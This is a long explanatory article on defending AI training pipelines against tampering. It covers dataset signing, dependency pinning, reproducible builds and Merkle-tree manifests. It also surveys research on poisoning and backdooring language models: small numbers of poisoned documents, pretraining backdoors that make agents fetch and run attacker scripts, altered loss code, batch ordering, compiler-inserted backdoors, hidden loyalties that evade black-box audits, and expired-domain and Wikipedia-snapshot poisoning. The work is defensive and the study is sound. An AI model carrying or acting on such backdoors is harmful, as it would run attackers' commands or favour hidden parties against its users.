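# Dataset signing, dependency pinning and reproducible builds as defences against training-time compromise

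## What can be tampered with on the way to a trained model, and what do the three defences check?

Training-time compromise is tampering with data, code, tools or machines, before or during the training of an AI model, so that the model or the system that trains it serves an attacker. Organisations use three defences against it. With dataset signing, a publisher issues a signed list of fingerprints for a dataset's files, and anyone using the data checks their copy against the list before training. With dependency pinning, a project records exactly which outside software packages it uses and refuses any others. A reproducible build produces bit-for-bit identical output whenever anyone builds the same source code in the same specified environment, so a second party can rebuild a program and compare the result with the published one.

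Pinning and reproducible builds come from software security, and dataset signing applies the software practice of signing to data. In a 2023 post, Google compared a training run to a build, because it turns inputs into an output, and training data to a dependency, because the build consumes it. Google also explained that the steps leading to a model need protection because inspecting the finished model isn't enough to tell whether someone has planted bad behaviour in it, much as reading a compiled program is a poor way to find malware.

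### One pipeline and eight places to tamper with it

Suppose a team takes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on 2 million web documents totalling 2 terabytes. The team writes its own training code, but that code relies on 180 packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public registry for Python packages. All this software goes into a container image, a bundle that starts up the same way on every machine, and the image runs on a cluster of GPUs. The cluster also holds cloud passwords, SSH keys for logging in to other machines, and the weights themselves.

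An attacker can act at eight points.

1. The data's source. Strangers run the websites, and any of them can change a page before the team collects it. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, a paper on checking datasets and models as they load onto a GPU, recall a less obvious route that Carlini and colleagues discovered. Where a published dataset points to files at web addresses, an attacker who acquires an expired domain name controls whatever that address now delivers.

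2. Transfer and storage. Gan and Ghodsi count three openings here: the journey between provider, hub and user, the hub itself (a site such as Hugging Face that hosts models and datasets), and the user's own disks. The disks matter because of insiders. Their example is an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance. A team that checks its 2 terabytes on arrival and trains a month later has left a month uncovered, which is why they want a check before every use.

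3. A package. On March 24, 2026 a criminal group, TeamPCP, uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that gives applications one interface to many language models, as Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) reported. Some packages do their damage even before anyone uses them. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, a draft threat list from the specification Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, describes scripts that run during installation, when controls on the build or the running program have yet to start.

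4. The release pipeline behind the package, meaning the automated system that builds, signs and publishes it. LiteLLM is the example again. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), on October 21 an attacker worked through three engineers' GitHub accounts: one to change the pipeline and trigger a release, one to approve it and one to delete the records. The malicious version then came out through the official channel. The team in the example depends on as many as 180 such pipelines and runs none of them. Each package also has dependencies of its own, with the same weak points.

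5. The team's own training code. An insider, or someone with an insider's password, can edit it. *(A)iSpy* (2026), a paper on attacks through machine-learning infrastructure, points to earlier work that planted malicious behaviour through the loss, the number that training tries to make small. Review by a second person helps, but SLSA lists no control against two trusted people who collude.

6. The compiler and drivers. *(A)iSpy* also cites a demonstration in which small floating-point differences introduced by a compiler turned a benign model into a backdoored one, a model with hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular input. The best-known attack on a build in ordinary software is SolarWinds, where, as SLSA's *Supply chain threats* recounts, attackers took over the build platform and injected malicious behaviour during each build.

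7. The base model. Somebody may have trained a backdoor into the weights before the team downloaded them. But the weights can also be perfectly clean. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attacker who re-uploads a benign model with altered wrapper code, the small program that loads the model and passes text in and out. A fingerprint of the weights alone would match.

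8. The run itself. SLSA's list includes an attacker with administrator rights on the host machine who alters a virtual machine's memory while a build is under way. Nothing in that attack is special to compiling, so it works on a training job too. Checking every input file beforehand doesn't help, because the change comes afterwards.

### A changed model and a compromised machine

Tampering at any of these points can have two different outcomes. Either the model differs from the one the team meant to train, or the model is fine but the attacker controls the training machine, with its keys and weights. The entry point doesn't reliably predict the outcome, so bad data doesn't necessarily produce a bad model, and a bad package doesn't necessarily steal passwords.

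A malicious dataset can attack the software that reads it, even if no model is ever trained on it. In July 2026 an intruder used one to run code on a Hugging Face data-processing worker, then collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

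A bad package can also change the model. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) examines attackers who compromise a library to control the random numbers used in training. Those numbers determine the order of the data, the starting weights and which parts of the network dropout switches off at each step. An attacker who controls them can make the model worse, or weaken its privacy and fairness, without altering any document. *(A)iSpy* describes a hybrid attack, in which malicious middleware changes the model to hide the secret training recipe inside it, so that releasing the model also leaks the recipe.

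The repairs also differ. After the October LiteLLM release, a researcher at the security firm Aikido told anyone who had installed it to replace their credentials, even if they had since updated. The malware ran whenever Python started, whether or not a program used LiteLLM, so an unrelated data-cleaning script on the example cluster would have set it off. Replacing credentials doesn't fix a model that has already learned from poisoned data, so its team has to go back to a clean copy or train again. A team that discovers stolen keys can't assume its model is clean, because an intruder who can write to the cluster's storage can edit the documents or the half-trained weights.

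Public evidence of compromised machines is much stronger than public evidence of altered models. The security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the March LiteLLM attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, Help Net Security reported. The evidence of altered models consists of the ByteDance case, a good deal of laboratory work, and a claim that around a quarter of organisations had been victims of data poisoning. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, repeats that claim from other research. The agency doesn't say in its guidance what counted as poisoning, so the figure is weak evidence.

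### Hashes, signatures, attestations and logs

The three defences share a few cryptographic parts, which one example can illustrate. Suppose the team has just downloaded one of the 180 packages, onnx, which handles a common file format for models.

A hash, or digest, is a short fingerprint computed from a file. For example, SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file containing only the word "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba. Capitalising the h changes a single bit of the file, but the new digest begins 185f8db3 and has no visible relation to the first. A good hash function also makes it impractical to find two files with the same digest, so an attacker can't craft a malicious ONNX file that has the same digest as the genuine one. But a bare hash doesn't show who produced it, and an attacker who can replace the file on a website can probably also replace the digest printed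 next to it.

A digital signature fills that gap. The publisher computes the file's digest and signs it with a private key. The team recomputes the digest from the file it received and checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone has altered the file since it was signed, the check fails. The team still has to know whose key it is. Many projects use Sigstore for this, a set of open-source signing tools that ties each signature to an identity. PyPI's example of such an identity is a GitHub Actions workflow, an automated job attached to a particular code repository. With Sigstore, the publisher also doesn't have to guard a long-lived key.

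An attestation is a signed statement about a file. A provenance attestation records the source, pipeline and inputs used to make the file. Gan and Ghodsi explain that Sigstore's format has three layers. The innermost lists the files and their digests, the next adds a signature to that statement, and the outermost adds the certificates or public key needed to check the signature.

A transparency log is a public, append-only record of signatures in which anyone can detect later changes. A thief can still sign a release with a stolen identity, but if users accept only logged signatures, the thief has to leave an entry in the log, and the real publisher may notice a release it never made.

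ONNX publishes a command that checks all of this for one of its package files. If the command succeeds, nobody has modified the file, the project's own automated system built and published it, the signature can be audited in the log, and the publisher's identity matches the official repository. PyPI's *security model* cautions that attestations of this kind show where a package came from, not whether to trust it.

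### Integrity is not benignness

Dataset signing checks whether a team's 2 million training documents are the ones that somebody vouched for. The signature covers a manifest, which lists the files with their hashes, so a swapped document shows up as a mismatch. Dependency pinning checks whether the 180 packages in use are the ones the team chose earlier. The team's choices are usually recorded in a lockfile, which holds the exact version, and usually the hash, of every direct and indirect dependency. A reproducible build lets someone else check whether the binary, the compiled program that will run, comes from the given source code, by building the same source and comparing the results.

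None of the three defences tests whether the original was benign. If an attacker poisons a web page before the publisher signs the dataset, the signature still verifies and the team trains on the poisoned data. The Australian Signals Directorate says that checksums and signatures in general verify data against its source and miss any modification made before publication. Pinning has the same gap, and it is arguably worse there, because a team that pins a malicious version will keep installing it until somebody notices. With reproducible builds, if the public source code contains malicious lines, every honest rebuild will reproduce them.

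Integrity checks still mean that the team has to trust far fewer people: only whoever vouched for the file, at the moment they did so, rather than everyone who could have touched it between its publication and the start of training. Google also argues that if models are signed, a tampered one would either fail verification or lead back to the account that signed it. But these checks can't show whether the person who vouched for a file is trustworthy. SLSA concedes that its controls offer no direct mitigation against a producer who deliberately ships something harmful, and it leaves the choice of whom to trust as a judgement call.

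### What would count as defence in depth

People often describe a stack of such measures as defence in depth, a term with both strict and loose definitions. The strict one comes from nuclear safety, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines it as a series of consecutive, independent levels of protection that would all have to fail before anyone came to harm. The security definitions gathered in *Defence-in-Depth*, a page from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, are often looser. One from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires only barriers across the layers and missions of an organisation, so almost any collection of security tools would qualify.

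Suppose three checks each miss a given attack one time in ten. If the attack has to get past all three, and their failures are independent, it succeeds 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or once in a thousand attempts. If each check guards a different entrance, the attacker has to get past only one and succeeds once in ten attempts. If the checks differ in quality, a sensible attacker picks the weakest. Guarding every entrance is still worth doing, even though the miss rates don't multiply. NIST calls this *defense-in-breadth*, which means reducing risk at every stage of a system's life cycle.

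In the example pipeline, only the dataset signature applies to a document poisoned at its source, and the document passes that check if it was poisoned before signing. Two checks can catch a package altered in its release pipeline. The recorded hash keeps the package out while the team stays on the version it chose earlier. At the next upgrade, an independent rebuild can expose the alteration, provided the attacker left the public source code clean. This is defence in depth in the strict sense, but it covers only a small part of the software side and depends on the two checks failing independently. An attacker with enough of the project's accounts could change the source as well as the pipeline, and the rebuild would then match the altered package.

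## How little tampering is enough to compromise a model in training?

In one set of experiments, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in a model trained on 260 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Other researchers planted backdoors by changing a calculation in the training code, the order of the examples, or the compiler instead of the data. Ordinary tests of the finished model tend to miss these backdoors, which is the main reason to check what goes into training. However, the figure of 250 holds for one simple behaviour. The laboratory evidence is also far stronger than the evidence from real attacks.

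### A near-constant number of documents

Earlier studies of pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more data, so on that assumption larger models are safer because an attacker needs more documents to poison them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and scattering 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger, the input that sets off a backdoor.

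Success was measured by how much the trigger raised perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents didn't work. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, so roughly one in 620,000 of the largest model's training tokens was poisoned. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the training data, as was previously assumed, the attack would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

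A second experiment taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. *TARE* (2026), a paper on measuring the drawbacks of backdoor defences, reports a similar threshold using different test software and a much smaller model of 410 million parameters. In its tests, 50 poisoned documents worked only part of the time, 250 worked in all three runs, and using more had no further effect.

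*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a possible mechanism, worked out for a single artificial neuron. Let π be the poisoned share of the data and α the trigger strength needed for the attack to work. If the neuron can't learn new features, α grows as π^(−1/2). If it can, it develops a detector for the trigger, and α grows only as π^(−1/4). So when the poisoned share falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger has to become 100 times stronger without feature learning, but only 10 times stronger with it. Because dilution still requires a stronger trigger, this model accounts for a weak dependence on the poisoned share but not for a strictly constant number of poisoned examples.

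### More dangerous behaviours need more poison

Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish on cue, which is a nuisance. They chose that behaviour because they could measure it without further training, and they didn't test whether it survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In their language-switching experiment, continued training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

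Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both gaps in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used clean data to turn each one into an agent that carries out requests by running commands on a computer. They trained each model first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server.

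With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, about 500,000 documents, the backdoor survived all three stages. The most successful trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name. The 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of the prompts that contained such a path, and in about half of all individual attempts. A rare string of symbols worked on only 10.5% of prompts. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command.

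With 250 documents, the result was zero at all three model sizes. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest agent responded on 1.4% of prompts. With 50,000 documents, the rates at the three sizes were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, in training sets of different lengths. These were single runs, and they vary too much to establish whether the number of documents or their share of the training set matters for this behaviour. But they do rule out 250 documents as a general threshold. The version of this attack that works well used about 2,000 times as many.

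Straight after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter model responded to the backdoor trigger on 30% of prompts on average. That rose to 92% once the model had learned the chat format from clean examples. A team could therefore download a base model, test it, see little sign of a backdoor, and then unknowingly strengthen the backdoor by fine-tuning on clean examples. The most effective documents stated the malicious rule as a fact in ordinary prose. Imitation chat transcripts, which are easier to filter out, reached only 3.2% with the same trigger.

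Success rose with model size in these experiments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues found the reverse in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), where the goal was to make a model favour one company over a competitor. In their 1.3-billion-parameter model, poison at 0.1% shifted the preference by 19 percentage points after pretraining, but by only 2.6 points after clean fine-tuning. In their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the shift fell from 18.6 points to 7.4. A plausible reason for the difference is that ordinary fine-tuning constantly affects a model's general preferences but rarely includes a backdoor's trigger, so the response to the trigger goes uncorrected. Neither group tested a model close to the size of current commercial ones.

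### Getting the documents into the training set

Writing 250 documents is easy, but getting them past the people who collect and filter the data is harder. Graf and colleagues estimated an attacker's chance of doing this by posting comments on other people's websites. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the language and quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data.

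At that rate, 250 poisoned pages take about 190,000 attempts, which is within the reach of automated commenting. The true number may be higher, because nobody has shown that 250 short comments have the same effect as the longer documents in the Souly experiments. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while those documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The 500,000 documents of the command-running attack would take about 385 million attempts. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, so their estimate doesn't account for server-side spam controls. An attacker can also use other routes, such as buying expired domains, which dataset signing partly addresses.

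### Fine-tuning data

The team in the running example is fine-tuning, which usually involves far less data than pretraining. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack needed roughly the same number of poisoned examples whether the clean data consisted of 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

The number of poisoned examples needed varies with the behaviour here as well. *SilentCall* (2026) examines backdoors that make an agent issue hidden calls to outside tools. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common from about 1,000. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that 100 poisoned examples were enough for an attack that extracts private training data from a model. The model reproduced about 6% to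 7.5% of the data almost word for word, and this share hardly changed when the training set grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples.

If 1,000 poisoned examples were enough in the team's set of 2 million documents, they would make up one document in 2,000. A reviewer who read 1,000 documents at random would have a 61% chance of seeing none of them.

Even reading every document might not show whether a dataset will compromise a model. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on small poisoned sets that failed to produce a backdoor, then mixed the same poisoned examples with clean ones in the same format and got a reliable backdoor. If every training example pairs the trigger with the bad behaviour, the data doesn't identify which feature of the input matters. Clean examples without the trigger resolve the ambiguity. *SilentCall* similarly reports that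 clean data keeps the backdoor conditional, and that the backdoor stops being hidden when there is more poisoned data than clean data. So a filter that scores each document separately can underestimate the effect of the whole dataset.

### Clean data and altered code

An attacker who can change the training code doesn't need to touch the dataset. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, changed only the part that computes the loss. Normally this code compares the model's outputs with the correct answers. Their version also makes altered copies of the examples in memory, with the trigger added and the attacker's answers attached. It then returns a weighted sum:

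ℓ = α₀ℓ_main + α₁ℓ_backdoor + α₂ℓ_evasion

The first term is the ordinary loss on the real task. The second is small when the model has learned the backdoor, and the optional third is small when the model would get past known backdoor detectors. The attacker never sees the training data or the resulting model, so the code computes suitable values of α during training.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted several behaviours this way. A single pixel changed how an image classifier labelled a picture. A model that counted faces in photographs also learned to identify particular people, and a model that judged reviews rated any review containing a certain name as positive. The attack never changes the stored dataset, so the dataset's signature would still verify.

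Someone who reads the code can find the alteration, and the extra calculations slow training, although the attacker can limit the delay by waiting until training has nearly finished. Automated tests were a weak defence when the paper came out. In three popular libraries, they checked the shape of the loss but not its value, partly because randomness in the hardware and operating system makes the exact value hard to predict.

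### Genuine examples in a chosen order

Models learn from small groups of examples called batches, and training assumes that the examples come in random order. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues found in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) that an attacker who controls the order can damage a model or plant a backdoor using only genuine, correctly labelled examples.

The mathematics explains why order matters at all. Write θ₁ for the starting weights, η for the size of each training step, L_j for the loss on batch j, and ∇ for the direction in which that loss rises fastest. After N steps the weights are approximately

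θ₁ − η Σ_j ∇L_j(θ₁) + η² Σ_j Σ_{k<j} ∇∇L_j(θ₁) ∇L_k(θ₁).

Unlike the first sum, the second depends on the order of the batches, and the attacker exploits this. To choose the order, the attacker uses loss estimates from a separate small model trained on the same batches.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the model normally reached 90.5% accuracy on test images. When the attack rearranged individual examples, accuracy never got above about 31%. Rearranging whole batches lowered accuracy by 11 to 12 points on CIFAR-10 and by almost nothing on a set of news articles. A team would notice the larger of these losses.

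The backdoor version is harder to notice. The attacker picks genuine examples that together change the weights much as a poisoned batch would. The trigger worked 91% of the time for an attacker with access to the model and 68% for one without, compared with 99% for ordinary poisoned data. The first two rates varied between runs by 13 and 19 points respectively, and the experiments used small image classifiers. The attack code could sit in the operating system, the disk, the storage manager or the software that picks random samples. Control of the random numbers, which the 2026 work on compromised libraries examines, would let an attacker influence which examples are picked through a single package.

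### Backdoors from the compiler

A team can train clean weights on clean data with clean code and still deploy a backdoored model. *ImpNet* (2022) describes an attack that adds the backdoor while a compiler converts the trained model into a form that runs efficiently on particular hardware. Auditing the training data or the model's design won't reveal the backdoor, because neither contains it. The triggers are imperceptible and too complex for a defender to find by chance. Existing defences couldn't reliably detect the attack, though some might weaken it with extra computation.

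This compromise happens after training, but it enters through the same software supply chain. *ImpNet* advises users of safety-critical models to reject models compiled by someone else and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify. The attack described earlier that uses small floating-point differences makes the compiled model behave differently from the original, so testing before compilation can miss it.

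### Why testing the finished model isn't enough

Measuring a model's performance is the simplest test, but it gives almost no information about backdoors. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Behaviour that depends on a trigger will usually appear only in tests that contain the trigger, which the tester doesn't know.

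*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that some backdoors are infeasible to detect by querying the model. In its first construction, the attacker adds a check for a valid digital signature to the model. If the input carries a signature made with the attacker's private key, the model gives the output the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves as before. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference. The proof assumes that nobody can forge signatures efficiently, which ordinary software security also relies on.

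Inspecting the weights might expose such a check, but in the second construction the backdoor is undetectable even to someone who has the full model and the training data. The attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on that data and tampers only with the randomness. The proof covers particular algorithms that learn from randomly generated features, and it doesn't establish that anyone can do the same to a large language model. It does mean that a verified dataset and training code that looks correct can't, in general, guarantee that a model has no backdoor.

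*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a later result that favours the defender when the attacker can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples. To install a backdoor, training has to teach the model to tell inputs with the trigger from inputs without it. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure to get a detector. If the backdoor fires on 95% of inputs with the trigger and 1% of other inputs, the detector will miss 5% of triggers and raise a false alarm on 1% of other inputs. If the trigger follows a rule too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails too. In experiments on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct every effective backdoor.

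The two results are compatible because they concern different attackers. Kaneko's result doesn't cover attackers who control the randomness or the weights, which excludes much of what a malicious package or compiler could do. The proof also requires poisoned examples that resemble the inputs that later trigger the backdoor, so it doesn't seem to cover documents that merely state a malicious rule in prose, like those of Hu and colleagues. The defender also needs labelled examples of the trigger, which a team doesn't have if it has never seen its backdoor activate. The result is therefore more useful for investigating a known backdoor than for certifying that a model has none.

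*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tests models with a hidden allegiance to a particular party that shows only in specific circumstances. When 3% to 12.5% of the training data was poisoned, five techniques that examine only inputs and outputs detected the allegiance at most 3.3% of the time. Screening the training data worked better. A language model rated how concerning each example looked. At the highest poison level, five of the seven examples with the top rating were poisoned, and at the lowest level, one of three was. These counts are very small, and they don't show how many poisoned examples went unflagged.

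Monitoring a deployed agent's actions is more promising than questioning the model beforehand. *SilentCall* reports a series of detectors that caught every hidden tool call in its tests and raised false alarms in 1.73% of harmless cases. Hu and colleagues also recommend checking commands before an agent runs them, because the agent eventually has to issue the malicious command, whatever the trigger is. But these checks may miss a model that gives subtly bad advice, because it may never take a recognisably malicious action.

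### What attackers have done outside the laboratory

Public accounts of the LiteLLM and Hugging Face incidents report stolen credentials but no altered models. The ByteDance intern did sabotage models, but not through a compromised package. The backdoors described above from poisoned documents, altered loss calculations, chosen batches and compilers were all planted by researchers in their own models.

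The lack of a confirmed case in which a package altered a model is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. A good backdoor leaves performance unchanged, and a company rushing to replace stolen passwords has no obvious reason to examine its models' weights. The attackers also had enough access, in principle, to alter a model. LiteLLM malware that ran whenever Python started would also have run at the start of a training job, where it could have changed the loss calculation. Stealing passwords is simpler and pays sooner, which probably explains the lack of confirmed cases better than any difficulty in reaching the model.

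## What does signing a dataset prove, and which poisoning does it stop?

A valid signature on a dataset proves that a team's copy is bit-for-bit identical to the data a particular signer signed. Signing therefore stops later poisoning, such as a file swapped on a hub or a label edited on the team's own disks. It doesn't stop poison that was already in the data, including documents an attacker planted on the open web for the publisher to collect.

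### Two million records and one signature

A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so a signed manifest of the example team's 2 million documents would hold 64 megabytes of hashes. That's small next to 2 terabytes of data, but anyone checking a single document would need the whole list.

A Merkle tree reduces the list to a single hash. The publisher hashes each record to get the leaves of the tree, then joins the leaves in pairs and hashes each pair:

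parent = H(left ‖ right)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means concatenation. The publisher keeps pairing and hashing the results in the same way until only one hash, the root, remains. Changing any record changes its leaf and every hash on the path from that leaf to the root. The publisher signs the root and enters the signature in a transparency log.

Each level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. The team needs 21 levels, which hold 2,097,152 records, because 20 hold only 1,048,576. To prove that one document belongs to the dataset, the publisher supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, for a total of 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. The verifier hashes the document, combines the result with the 21 hashes in turn, and compares the final value with the signed root. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses such a tree so that a trainer can commit to a whole dataset without revealing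 its documents. A team that already has all the data doesn't need these proofs, because it can recompute the root.

The tree protects only what the publisher includes in its leaves. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), each leaf is a hash of a text together with its label, source, licence and a digest of the preprocessing. If the publisher hashed only the text, an attacker could change the label without changing the hash.

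Before training, the team checks that the signature belongs to the expected publisher, recomputes the root from its own copy of the data, and stops if the result differs from the signed root. A match doesn't show that the team then trained on this data, which takes a different kind of proof. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* notes the same limit in its own scheme, which establishes that the records are intact but not that anyone trained on them correctly.

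### Buying expired domains

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, not collections of images. LAION-400M, for example, is an index of about 400 million addresses with captions, and users download the images from the original websites. Publishers work this way because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can change the data at an address after the publisher visits it and before a user does. The paper calls this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the user see different data at the same address.

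An attacker can take over some of a dataset's images without breaking into a website, by buying domain names whose owners have stopped paying for them. Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets and priced the ones for sale. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. A revised table covering thirteen datasets gives a range of 0.01% to 0.61%. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but COYO-700M, which was released during the study, was vulnerable from its first day. Collecting it had taken nearly a year, so 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

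The cheapest attack cost $60 and covered 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M. To test whether this was enough, the researchers trained an image model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images per target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, on their own machines. They couldn't alter captions, which are fixed in the index, so they chose images whose captions already suited the attack. The model gave the intended wrong label for 60% of the target pictures. In a second test, a safety filter wrongly flagged 90% of the target pictures as indecent. These percentages are rough because each test had only ten targets and there was a single training run, but the attack clearly works with far fewer images than $60 could buy.

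People were still downloading the datasets, too. The researchers bought six lapsed domains for each dataset, returned an error to every image request, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already tried the attack. In Conceptual Captions 3M, the older dataset for which they had the original images, they found one domain that had changed both its owner and its images, and the new owner was using it to show advertisements.

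Hashes stop this attack completely if the publisher takes them before the attacker gets control of the domain. The publisher adds a hash of each image to the index, and the download program discards any image that doesn't match. The paper's reviewers complained that the attack therefore works only on datasets without standard integrity protection. Carlini and colleagues agreed, but replied that every large-scale dataset released in the previous decade lacked it.

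### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Hashes don't help against the other attack in the same paper. Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and instead publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which many training sets include. Copying of the English edition starts on the 1st and 20th of each month. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if the software copies the article before they do, the snapshot keeps the bad edit permanently.

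Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could edit an article shortly before the snapshot software reached it, which they called frontrunning. The software went through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so they could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about 30 minutes. They made no edits themselves. They combined the errors in their predictions with 18 months of data on how quickly editors reverse changes, and estimated that 6.5% of such edits would get into the English snapshot. About 32% of reversals took more than an hour, so an attacker's timing wouldn't have to be exact.

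The researchers call that estimate conservative, but it assumes that Wikipedia doesn't block an account that edits many articles, and they don't expect a real attacker to reach that rate. Smaller editions were often easier targets because their snapshots take less time and are easier to predict. In 22 of the 35 other languages they examined, the estimated rate was higher than in English, and the highest was 25.3%.

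The bad edit is in the snapshot before anyone computes a hash, so the signature covers it too. A team that insists on the signed copy would be worse off than someone reading the live page, because an editor has since removed the edit there.

The proposed defences change the timing of the snapshot instead. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker would have to keep a bad edit in place for much longer. If editors take Δ hours to notice vandalism and the copying takes T hours, this protects about 1 − Δ/T of the articles. With the paper's figures of 2.5 and 24 hours, that's roughly 90%. Wikipedia could also copy everything, wait, and apply the corrections trusted editors make during the wait before releasing the snapshot. On English Wikipedia, extending the wait from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from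 50% to 90%.

Both defences depend on someone noticing the edit. They're weaker for articles that few people read, and they fail against changes that look valid to a human editor but affect a model. Most of the web has no editors. Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has neither a trusted clean version to compare with nor a curator who could detect malicious changes. If the example team took its 2 million documents from ordinary websites, waiting a day before signing would achieve very little. The researchers suggest trusting an image and caption only if the same pair appears on many different websites, so an attacker would have to poison more sites, but they leave the details to future work.

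### Harmless changes that break the hash

Websites often resize, crop and re-encode their images, and any of these changes produces a new hash. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect on Conceptual Captions 3M, for which they had the original files from 2018. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict hash check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, 62% of those still online, although almost all of them were presumably harmless.

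A perceptual hash stays the same when an image changes only slightly, and COYO-700M includes hashes of this kind. But an attacker can design a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original, so tolerating slight changes removes most of the protection. The paper doesn't offer a way to keep the changed images without losing security.

By the 2024 version of the paper, maintainers had added SHA-256 hashes of the image contents to four LAION datasets, Conceptual Captions 3M and its larger successor. The researchers also added an option to check the hashes to img2dataset, the download program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. But LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional because, as the researchers put it, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Three other large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

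Users may not check the hashes a publisher provides. Two older sets of face photographs, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes. The researchers examined the six most popular download scripts for each set and found only one per set that could verify them, and for PubFig the user had to run the check separately. A publisher can also hash the wrong data. LAION had released a version of one dataset with hashes of the web address and the caption but not of the image, so they couldn't stop an attacker from replacing the image.

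False mismatches are mainly a problem for datasets that consist of web addresses. If the publisher distributes the actual files, nobody re-encodes them on the way, so a mismatch means damage or tampering. The example team can therefore avoid the loss by downloading its documents once, storing them and signing the stored copy. The signature would protect the data after the download, but it couldn't show whether a page had changed between the publisher's visit and the team's.

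### Labels edited after signing

An attacker who can edit the stored data may be able to poison a model by changing only the labels. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a small classifier to recognise vehicles by sound, using about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne. When he changed the labels of 48 truck recordings to "car", the resulting models mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars on average, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

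Overall accuracy couldn't have revealed much, because only 2.7% of the recordings were trucks. If a class makes up a share β of the test data, getting every member of it wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most β, so attacks on rarer classes are easier to hide.

Dahme's defence puts the label into the leaf, along with the record's identifier and the hashes of its files. Changing one label then changes the root, and the program will not load the data. This works well against someone who edits the labels after signing. It fails if the company that labelled the recordings was dishonest or compromised from the start, even though Dahme counts that company as a possible attacker.

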